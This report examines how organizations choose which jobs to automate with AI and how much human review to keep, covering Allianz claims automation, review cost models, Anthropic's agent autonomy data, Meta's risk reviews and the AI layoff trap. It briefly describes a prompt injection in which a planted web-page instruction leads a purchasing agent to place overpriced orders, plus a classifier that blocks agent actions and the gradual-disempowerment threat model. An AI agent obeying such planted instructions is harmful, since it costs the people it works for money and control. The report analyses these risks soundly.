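# Deploying Organizations as the Decision-Makers over Automating Human Roles

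## What an organization decides when it automates work

Organizations now use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that their employees used to do. Insurers use it to read invoices and pay claims, banks use it to spot fraud and model credit risk, and software companies use it to write code. Each organization's automation decision consists of choosing which function the AI system takes over and how much of its output a person still checks.

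People argue about this decision mainly because of who bears the loss when it goes wrong. AI systems make mistakes, and checking for them takes paid staff time. But a customer whose claim is wrongly rejected by the software may bear much of the loss, despite having had no say in whether a claims handler would review the claim first.

### Deployers and developers

A deployer is an organization that uses an AI system in its own work, whoever built the system. A developer is the company that builds the model or system. (The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has its own definitions, and calls the company that puts a system on the market under its own name the provider.)

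In finance, deployers mostly build on other companies' models. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on answers from 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 63% ran internal workflows on outside foundation models (large general-purpose models), and 76% used OpenAI's models. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, found a similar dependence among the 347 insurers it surveyed, which tend to buy finished products or build on models that others trained.

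The typical deployer chose the task and how to check the work, but did not make the model. Firms, vendors and regulators disagree about who is therefore responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with 18% of the firms themselves and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to settle responsibility case by case.

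One company can also be both deployer and developer. Anthropic builds the Claude models and uses them in its own research. Its June 2026 publication *When AI builds itself* described handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that by August Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. About 30,000 AI agents (systems that take a series of actions with tools rather than giving a single answer) were doing research and engineering work there. Anthropic faces the same decision about its researchers' work that an insurer faces about its claims handlers' work, but Anthropic can also retrain the system if it dislikes the results.

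### Function and review are separate choices

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that the amount of supervision an AI agent gets can be chosen separately from its capabilities. They take one agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They describe five ways to run it, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries. When the user is an observer, the agent writes the whole report alone, and the user can only read its activity log or press an emergency off-switch. Even a fairly weak agent can run alone if the task is simple and well defined.

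Feng and colleagues assign this choice to the developers of agents, and developers do make part of it, since a deployer cannot easily approve each step of a product that cannot pause for approval. But in Feng and colleagues' example of the approver role, the user specifies beforehand which actions need approval, and a deployer could write that list for all its staff. Grading automation this way also long predates language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment.

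Human review means that a person checks an AI output or action and can change or stop it. Human oversight, which some laws require, is the broader arrangement that lets people monitor, understand, override and stop an AI system. For example, a claims handler who reads a proposed payout is reviewing it. Oversight also includes the handler's training, the dashboard that would show a rising error rate, and the manager with authority to switch the system off.

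*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes experts moving from doing a task to overseeing a system that does it. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for an overseer to be effective: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A deployer can provide the power to intervene by putting a button on a screen, but the other three conditions take staffing, training and time.

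### Five grades of review

The amount of human review ranges from a person doing the work to nobody checking it. The German insurer Allianz has claims systems at several points in that range.

At the highest level of human involvement, a person does the work with AI help. For example, in 2024 Allianz launched Insurance Copilot, a tool for motor claims in Austria. It summarizes the file, compares the invoice with the description of the incident, points out discrepancies and drafts emails. The claims handler verifies the information and decides on coverage and payment.

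One step down, the AI does the work and a person approves each output. In July 2025 Allianz started using seven AI agents in Australia to process claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. One agent checks the policy, one checks that there was a storm, one looks for fraud, one calculates the payment, and others plan the work, protect data and write a summary. A person then decides whether to pay. The agents' part takes less than five minutes, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, and a claim that used to take several days now takes a day or a few hours.

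At the next grade a person handles only the exceptions. In German pet insurance, Allianz's software reads the vet's invoice, compares it with the policy and pays the claim, but passes uncertain cases to a human expert. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of pet claims were fully automated in 2025. Despite the name, Feng and colleagues' "approver" also belongs at this grade, because the agent contacts that user only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action.

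In the next grade down, a person checks a sample of results afterwards. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* explains that staff regularly check a sample of the automatic pet payouts. The German system therefore combines two grades, with people handling the uncertain cases before payment and spot-checking the rest after it. Sampling cannot stop a particular mistake from reaching a customer, but it can show that mistakes have become common.

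At the lowest grade nobody looks. The system acts, and the organization hears of an error only if somebody complains.

Allianz describes its approach across these systems as "human in the loop". It uses the phrase both for the Austrian system, where a handler decides every claim, and for the German one, where an employee sees a sample of payouts after the money has gone, so readers can tell little from it about how much checking takes place. A deployment can also move from one grade to another without much notice. In November 2025 Allianz said that a professional confirmed every food-spoilage payout. In March 2026 it said that potential rejections went to experienced handlers, but not whether a person still signed each approval. If nobody does, that system has moved from approval to exceptions.

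There are few figures on how common each grade is, and they are already old. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found some automated decision-making in 55% of the AI uses that firms reported, and fully autonomous decisions in 2%. Agents have spread since then. In the 2026 Cambridge survey, 52% of financial firms were at least piloting them. The Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority are running a new survey, and the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected its results by the end of the year.

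### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule gives the shape of the answer. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not an estimate from any firm's accounts. It has five terms:

- p, the AI's error rate
- q, the chance that a reviewer catches an error
- D, the total damage that one uncaught error does
- b, the share of that damage that the deployer bears
- r, the cost of one review

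Without review, the average case costs the deployer p × b × D in damage. With review, only the errors that the reviewer misses do damage, so the average falls to p × (1 − q) × b × D, and the deployer pays r on top. The difference between the two damage figures is p × q × b × D. A deployer that counts only its own costs therefore keeps review if

p × q × b × D > r

Everyone affected, taken together, would keep it if

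p × q × D > r

The two conditions differ only by b. When b is below one, part of the damage falls on someone other than the deployer (an externality), and the deployer has no reason of its own to pay to prevent that part.

At a hypothetical claims desk, the AI gets 2% of cases wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error does 500 euros of damage. The insurer bears half of that damage, in rework and lost customers, and the claimants bear the other half. Each review takes a few minutes of a handler's time, which costs 4 euros.

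| AI error rate | Damage avoided per case, everyone | Damage avoided per case, deployer | Cost of one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €6.00 | €3.00 | €4.00 |
| 1% | €3.00 | €1.50 | €4.00 |

At a 2% error rate, the insurer drops review even though review would prevent more damage than it costs. Over 10,000 claims, the AI makes 200 errors. Reviewers would catch 120 of them, preventing 60,000 euros of damage for 40,000 euros in wages. But the insurer would bear only 30,000 euros of that damage, so dropping review leaves it 10,000 euros better off and its customers 30,000 euros worse off. The insurer would keep review if it bore more than two-thirds of the damage, or if each review cost less than 3 euros.

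If a better model halves the error rate, review avoids only 3 euros of damage per case for everyone combined and still costs 4, so it is no longer worthwhile even when all the damage is counted. With these numbers, review breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3% when everyone's losses are counted and about 2.7% when only the insurer's are. Between those rates, review is worthwhile overall but not for the insurer; outside them, the two calculations agree. Removing reviewers therefore doesn't by itself show that a firm is pushing costs onto other people. That judgment also requires knowing the error rate and the damage.

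The rule simplifies by assuming that a reviewer never makes a correct output wrong. It treats q and r as independent, although a deployer can usually cut r only by having people review faster. In the study by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. The rule also takes p as known, but a deployer that stops checking outputs can no longer measure its error rate, so it has reason to keep sampling them even where reviewing every case would waste money.

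Errors may also spread. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, have published a close relative of the rule that allows for this. In their illustrative case, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page on which someone has planted an instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. It then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly check. They write the expected cost per action as

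c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. If β is zero the answer is all or nothing, as in the simple rule: review everything when h exceeds c, and otherwise review nothing. Suppose instead that h is 80% of c and β is 1.5. The simple rule would drop review altogether, but in their model the cheapest policy leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed. Nobody has estimated these parameters for a real deployment, as the three of them say themselves, so the 8% shows a direction and no more. Still, it suggests that a rule built for separate claims will undervalue review of an agent whose mistakes feed its later actions.

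### Where the disagreements lie

There are four views on what determines how an organization automates work. One is that the deployer decides, because it chooses which function to automate and how much review the work gets, whatever the developer has built. A second is that competition decides, because a firm that keeps paying for reviewers after its rivals stop will lose business to them. A third is that firms automate selectively and keep people where they matter, without anyone forcing them to. A fourth is that the law must require human oversight, because a deployer that counts only its own costs will drop reviews that are worth having for society as a whole.

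Much of the dispute is about particular terms of the rule. Tax rules and cost accounting affect r, and the price of human work generally, if they favor software licences over reviewers' wages. Whether the people a deployer keeps can really check the work is a question about q. The legal question of what counts as a human decision is also partly about q, because when somebody signs without opening the file, q is close to zero, and the law must specify whether that counts as a review. When organizations bring people back after automation fails, the terms at issue are usually p and D, which they may have learned only after the reviewers left. Liability and insurance determine b. Internal approval, of the kind that banks require for their models, determines whether anybody estimates p and D before a system goes live. Employees' unapproved use of AI affects every term, because the rule assumes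 that the organization knows it has automated something. A claims handler who secretly pastes files into a chatbot has chosen both the function to automate and the amount of review, and the insurer may not find out.

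## The view that the deployer, not the model maker, decides

The case for treating the deployer as the real decision-maker is that a general-purpose model that can read an invoice and draft a decision can either assist a claims clerk or replace one, and the company buying it chooses between the two. Allianz, for example, chose to have a handler decide its Austrian motor claims and to let software settle many of its German pet claims.

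An insurer that buys access to such a model decides how to use it, and the developer sells the same model whatever the insurer decides. The insurer first chooses the function, such as drafting a recommendation or deciding the claim, and then grants permissions. Software that can read the claims file but has no access to the payment system cannot pay out on a fraudulent claim, however badly the model errs. The insurer also chooses how many handlers to keep and where doubtful cases go, for example to a specialist with an hour to spend on each or into a queue that two people clear on Friday afternoons.

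*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, offers some technical support for this view. It proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code, the ordinary software that runs the model, without running the agent. If this method works, much of an agent's autonomy depends on code that a customer can write for itself.

The developer often can't see what the customer has built. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same piece of work. When Claude orders a financial trade, Anthropic can't tell whether the trade is real or part of a test, and a person may check the result later in a system that Anthropic never sees. A developer that sees so little of the work is badly placed to decide how much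 review it needs.

### How much freedom users give an agent

Those admissions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. Through the API, they could see the work of thousands of customers, but only as separate tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message). They sampled 998,481 of these calls at random. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

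Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic explains both trends as a shift from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

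On the API, 80% of tool calls seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because when the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, they found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

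Anthropic concluded that users give models less latitude than the models can handle, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence is that the longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If the models' ability had been the limit, turns should have lengthened abruptly with each new release, but the growth was smooth. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic also compared its figures with an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

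If ability did not hold automation back, something on the users' side did, which would considerably strengthen the deployer view. But the evidence for the gap is inconclusive. METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs, and it comes from tests with no interruptions or real consequences. A sensible employer would also keep checking a model that fails half the time, so some of the gap may reflect ordinary prudence. Anthropic notes that the smooth growth could have other causes, since the product kept improving and people may have brought it more ambitious work.

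Anthropic's data from its own staff are consistent with a different explanation, that the developer's progress drove the deployer's choice. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is roughly what one would expect if people supervised the tool less as it got better.

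The model also does some of the supervising. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask, so the company describes autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product, which is a weaker claim than saying the deployer decides.

The study is at best indirect evidence about organizations. It covers one developer's products, and nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, where work is unusually easy to check because people can run the code and see whether it works. The Claude Code figures also describe users rather than employers. An engineer who turns approval off may be following company policy or ignoring it. The experienced users were also an unusual group. The sample included only people who had signed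 up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had opened about five a day.

### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, provides better evidence of an organization making the choice. For years its staff reviewed new features before launch to check whether they might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* that internal documents described automating up to 90% of these reviews.

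Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. Now the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then confirms that it has met them. People still review some projects, including some that carry new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team makes the decision.

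Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the system's decisions on projects that no person had assessed. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta changed both the amount of review and who inside the company could ask for one, moving that power from risk assessors to product teams, which it evaluates partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking. The deployer did decide here, but the people who would have argued for more review lost their say in the decision.

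Meta made this choice while under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The advocacy group EPIC and 35 other organizations summarized the order in *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025). Meta must assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product that uses consumer data, document its safeguards, and obtain an independent assessment of the whole program every two years. Their summary mentions no requirement that a person carry out each review. European law may have had more effect, since an internal announcement left decisions about EU products and user data with Meta's Irish headquarters.

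In October 2025 Meta went further and cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relayed a *New York Times* report. AI would review low-risk updates, subject to later human audits, and people would still review high-risk or novel ones. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes the company telling staff that, with better automation, "we don't need as many roles".

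By March 2026 the AI system was doing a first pass in most cases while experts double-checked its work. Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, described the aim in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". The post doesn't specify whether the experts check every review or a sample, which matters because Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*.

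Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the automated reviews are. Protti calls them faster and more accurate but gives no error rate. Meta has given a figure for a related function, content moderation, where staff complained in November 2026 that AI was wrongly removing posts. The company replied that in its latest tests, newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

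In some areas, Meta's managers could not automate as much as they wanted. Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) that the company laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 but dropped its planning for a second round in November. Staff were by then in open revolt, and internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta had hoped for. Still, the risk reviews show that a large deployer can redesign a function, choose who checks it and decide who may ask for a check. But Meta also builds AI itself and has thousands of engineers, and a firm that buys a finished product has much less freedom to make such choices.

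### Developers choose where deployers start

The main objection to the deployer view is that buyers can choose only among the options developers offer. A packaged product may have no setting that makes it wait for a person, and its pricing can make one kind of checking cheaper than another. Default settings also apply to every customer who doesn't change them.

In August 2026 Anthropic changed a default setting in Claude Code and, at the same time, a price. Until then, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve every file it wrote and every command it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had introduced an alternative, auto mode, in March. On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different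 default.

In auto mode, a separate automated classifier checks each action before it runs and is designed to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. So for customers who did nothing, a person now handles exceptions instead of approving each action. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on these plans for the classifier's extra computation, while the time employees spend approving actions costs their employer as much as before.

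Anthropic had reasons to think this would make its customers safer. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably by reflex. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

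The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers guarding a live product might do better. But the gap is wide. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a companion piece on Anthropic's site, adds that approving every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The new default may well be an improvement for most users.

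That doesn't answer the objection, which is about who made the choice. In the review rule's terms, Anthropic estimated q, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, found it low, and acted on that estimate for every customer who had not set a preference. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans, though its published results covered only Claude Code. People also use those apps for work other than coding, and an automated check that works well on shell commands may work less well on a letter to a customer.

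### Who changes the settings?

Defenders of the deployer view can reply that users are free to change a default, and many did override the old one. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some time either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands.

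But all of these users were moving toward less review, and they had a reason to act because the old default could interrupt them dozens of times a day. Users who would be better off checking more have no similar reason to change the new default, since it neither prompts nor annoys them. Anthropic's October update didn't include a count of people who had gone back to manual approval, so it is unclear how likely users are to stay with the new default.

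The latitude that users appeared to grant the agent in the February figures therefore came partly from the developer's default. Users then started with manual approval, and Anthropic noted that some of the rise in auto-approval with experience might be people getting around to changing the setting. If the researchers repeated the study now, they would probably find far more new users working without manual approval, even if nobody's trust in the agent had changed.

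Organizations have stronger controls than individuals. An administrator can fix one default for the whole company, turn auto mode off, or add actions that it must never allow. Garner Health used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass permission checks. Anthropic chose to feature both customers, and both moved toward automatic approval. Their cases show that a company can set its own policy, but not how many companies do.

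Small buyers can also change the setting at no cost, and a single user can switch modes with a keystroke. But a ten-person firm may have no one whose job includes noticing that the setting has changed. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for its Enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change, and promised them notice before it became their default. Team customers had one week between the announcement and the switch. A small firm that missed the announcement would also have missed Anthropic's advice, near the end, that people should still review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

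Whatever the defaults in Claude Code, the deployer still decides whether anyone reads the finished work. At Adobe, a team that maintains pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries runs Claude in auto mode, and its engineers review the completed changes. Auto mode can make that review harder to sustain. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, Anthropic found that users submitted about 25% more code changes. An employer facing that increase must spend less time reviewing each change, hire more reviewers, or let some of the code through unread.

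## The view that competition leaves deployers little choice

On the competition view, an employer's rivals largely determine how much AI-written code it can afford to review. If rivals stop using reviewers and cut their prices, an employer that keeps its reviewers must charge more than they do or earn less.

At the hypothetical claims desk, each review cost the insurer 1 euro more than it saved, so an insurer that kept reviewing would be 1 euro worse off per claim than a rival that stopped. A very profitable insurer can absorb that, but one with thin margins probably can't for long, unless customers will pay extra for a check they never see. But competition discourages reviews only when they cost the firm more than they save it. If the insurer bore all the damage, each review would save it 2 euros more than it cost, and a rival that stopped reviewing would be at a disadvantage.

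### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from single firms to whole societies. They observe that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Employers need workers, and governments need people to pay taxes and staff offices. As AI takes over that work, they argue, this reason to serve people weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. This can happen without any AI system seizing power.

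The argument applies to companies' decisions about automation. If AI systems come to choose investments and suppliers faster and better than managers do, a company that still has a person approve every such choice will lose business to companies that don't. Each board that hands over another decision is acting sensibly, given what its rivals are doing, but people's influence over the economy as a whole shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people's share of economic power falls though they may be getting richer, from an absolute loss, in which people can no longer secure what they need.

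Law could in principle relieve the competitive pressure to automate. But proponents of this view expect a loss of human influence in one area to spread to others, since largely automated firms can use their wealth to shape politics and culture, and through them the law. Governments also compete, so a country that restrains its own firms risks falling behind other countries, just as a cautious firm risks falling behind its rivals.

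The argument assumes that, with future AI systems, a person's involvement will cost a firm more than it contributes. Where AI still makes expensive mistakes and the firm pays for them, competition favors firms that have people check the AI's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that competition between firms has historically been a major force for human progress, because it drives down costs for a growing variety of products. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would now work against people because firms could, for the first time, do without them.

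Keeping people in their jobs might not prevent the loss either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people cede their judgment when they use language models, describes a scenario in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but the teams' output reflects different values from those the people would have expressed by themselves. A company could then report that humans remain involved in all its work, even as the work gradually stops reflecting what those humans care about.

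Jedlička (2026) replies most directly, objecting in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People organize against technologies that threaten them, institutions respond, and trends reverse. For example, the staff revolt at Meta may have helped stop a second round of layoffs there. The objection seems strong against the prediction of a slide that nobody resists, but it does less to show that a particular firm is free of competitive pressure, because a revolt at one company doesn't raise its rivals' costs. To remove that pressure, resistance would have to spread across the whole industry or produce a law.

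### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way in which sensible choices by separate firms can add up to a bad result. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the wages it saves. But workers are also customers, and most of the spending the displaced worker cuts would have gone to other firms.

The model describes one sector with N identical firms. Its other terms are:

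- w, what a worker costs per task
- c, what AI costs per task
- λ, the share of their income that workers spend on the sector's products
- η, the share of lost wages that displaced workers replace, through new jobs or benefits
- k, how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises as a firm automates more
- α, the share of its tasks that a firm automates

Automating one task saves the firm

s = w − c

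The displaced worker loses w, replaces a share η of it, and would have spent a share λ of the rest in the sector. The sector therefore loses demand of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Because AI and workers produce the same amount per task, the identical firms always have equal output, and each receives 1/N of customer spending. The firm that automates therefore loses only ℓ/N in sales, while its rivals lose the remaining ℓ(1 − 1/N). Here 1/N corresponds to b in the review rule, the share of the damage that the decision-maker bears.

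Firms automate the easiest tasks first. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating AI into the next one costs kα. The firm goes on until that cost uses up its net gain, which happens when s − ℓ/N = kα. Its automation rate is therefore

(s − ℓ/N)/k

A single manager running all N firms to maximize their joint profits would count the entire loss of demand and stop earlier, at

(s − ℓ)/k

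The gap between the two rates is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Suppose a worker costs 100 euros per task, AI costs 30 euros, and k is 100 euros. Workers spend half their income in the sector (λ = 0.5), and displaced workers replace 30% of their lost wages (η = 0.30). Automating a task saves 70 euros. The worker's income falls by 70 euros, of which 35 would have been spent in the sector. With five firms, a firm that automates a task loses only 7 of those 35 euros, so it keeps automating until the next task would cost 63 euros to integrate, which happens when it has automated 63% of its tasks. The firms' joint profits would be highest at 35%.

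| Number of firms | Demand loss the firm itself bears, per task | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €35.00 | 35% |
| 2 | €17.50 | 52.5% |
| 5 | €7.00 | 63% |
| 10 | €3.50 | 66.5% |
| Very many | close to €0 | 70% |

The extra automation hurts the firms as well as the workers. Each firm would earn an average of about 6.10 euros more per task at 35% automation than if nobody automated, but at 63% it earns only about 2.20 euros more. With very many firms, automation rises to 70% of the work, twice the cooperative rate, and with these numbers the gain over no automation disappears.

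The outcome is worse when AI saves little but is easy to install. If AI costs 80 euros per task and integration is free, automating a task saves a firm 20 euros and costs it 7 euros in sales, so all five firms automate everything. But each automated task costs the five firms a combined 35 euros in sales, more than the 20 euros it saves. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because every firm would be better off if all held back, yet each gains by automating. It is also an extreme case of so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity little.

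### Does the competition force anyone?

In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), the political writer John Ganz describes the paper's idea as Marx's concept of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. In that concept, competition compels each firm to do what keeps it in business, and the firms together undermine the conditions they all depend on.

That fits the second half of the model better than the first. In the basic version, nothing compels a firm to match its rivals. Its most profitable automation rate is 63% whether the other four firms automate 63% of their tasks or none. Their automation reduces its sales but doesn't change its choice. Competitors matter only because they bear most of the loss in demand that the firm's automation causes, and the first few matter most. In the example, going from one firm to two accounts for half of the possible increase in automation,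 and going from five firms to very many adds only seven percentage points.

Falk and Tsoukalas come closer to describing coercion when they assume that AI produces more per task than a worker does. A firm that automates faster than its rivals then increases its output and takes a larger share of the sector's sales. Since all the firms try this, none gains share, but each automates more than before. Better AI therefore widens the gap between the rate of automation firms choose and the rate that would maximize their joint profits, which stays the same.

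### Why most remedies fail in the model

In this model, a remedy changes firms' behavior only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. A universal basic income changes neither, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have a job. Customers spend more overall, but a firm that automates another task still saves 70 euros and loses 7. Falk and Tsoukalas add that higher spending may attract more firms into the sector, which would widen the gap.

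A tax on profits fails for a different reason. If the government takes a quarter of each firm's profit, the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, since they spend some of the money in the sector. But even if five firms gave away all their profits, the rate in the example would fall only from 63% to about 58%. No firm would do this voluntarily, because it would get back only 10 cents in sales for each euro it gave up.

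The table applies several remedies to the five firms in the example.

| Remedy | Rate firms choose | Rate that maximizes joint profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 58% | 35% |
| Retraining that doubles η to 0.60 | 66% | 50% |
| Pact among four of the five firms | 46% on average | 35% |
| Tax of €28 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

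Retraining narrows the gap by making automation less harmful, and firms respond by automating slightly more. Every member of the pact would gain by secretly breaking it, and firms can't easily observe how much work a rival has automated. By the time the others found out, the rival would have spent the money and dismissed the staff.

The tax that works is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes a harm for the part that falls on others. Here the tax is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 28 euros per automated task. The firm now weighs a saving of 70 euros against the tax of 28 and lost sales of 7, so it stops at 35%. Even a badly measured tax would help, because the loss of joint profit grows with the square of the gap between the actual automation rate and the rate that maximizes joint profit. Half the correct tax would remove three-quarters of that loss.

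Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that this tax is the only remedy, among those they compare, that corrects the problem. But a law capping automation at 35% would have the same effect on identical firms, and by their own formula, retraining would close the gap without any tax if displaced workers replaced all of their lost income. They also caution that their result on basic income concerns one simple design. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, disputes that result but accepts the tax. Santens would let companies avoid it by sharing their gains through a shorter working week, lower prices or payments to displaced workers.

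Taxing automation would require someone to define an automated task and count how many each firm has. Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could do this roughly, using payroll records and procurement audits. That seems optimistic when software takes over a third of the work in each of fifty jobs. Firms might also move automated work abroad. The US tax code currently favors automation, with an effective tax rate of 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026).

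Firms might not welcome the tax, even though they are caught in the trap. If the government kept the revenue, each firm in the example would earn less than it does with no tax. Firms would earn more only if the revenue were returned to them, which would leave none of it for the displaced workers.

In *Automation and Repression*, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model another reason for owners to want a common limit on automation. Firms' separate automation decisions increase capital's share of income, and the resulting inequality makes a successful revolt more likely. A state acting for the owners would therefore like to restrain automation. But it can also redistribute income or repress dissent. It prefers repression, which allows automation to continue, unless the threat of revolt is weak or capital is scarce. So even if owners all want to avoid the consequences of automation, they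 may not want less of it.

### What the model leaves out

The basic model holds wages fixed, but displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, so wages may fall, which makes replacing people less profitable. If the cost of a worker in the example fell from 100 to 60 euros, the firms would automate about 26% of tasks, and the gap would narrow from 28 percentage points to 17. It would close only as wages approached the cost of AI. Falk and Tsoukalas reasonably reject that as a solution, since workers would keep their jobs but lose most of their income.

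Treating the economy as a single sector matters more. Falk and Tsoukalas say this assumption understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. But it also makes the trap look like one an industry could fix itself. A laid-off claims handler does not spend half of their income on insurance. If λ were 0.05 instead of 0.5, five insurers would automate 69% of tasks, only slightly more than the 66.5% that would maximize their joint profits. Grocers, landlords and restaurants would bear almost all of the lost demand, so insurers would have little reason to agree on a limit, and a tax based on the insurers' own losses would be far too small.

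Across a whole economy, though, central banks could replace the missing demand by cutting interest rates, and governments could do so by spending more. The model includes neither response. It also measures losses in money. In the model, firms sell all their output at whatever price customers' spending supports, so when workers spend less, prices fall while the quantity of goods stays the same. Customers who kept their incomes can then buy more, but the totals for profits and wages leave out this gain.

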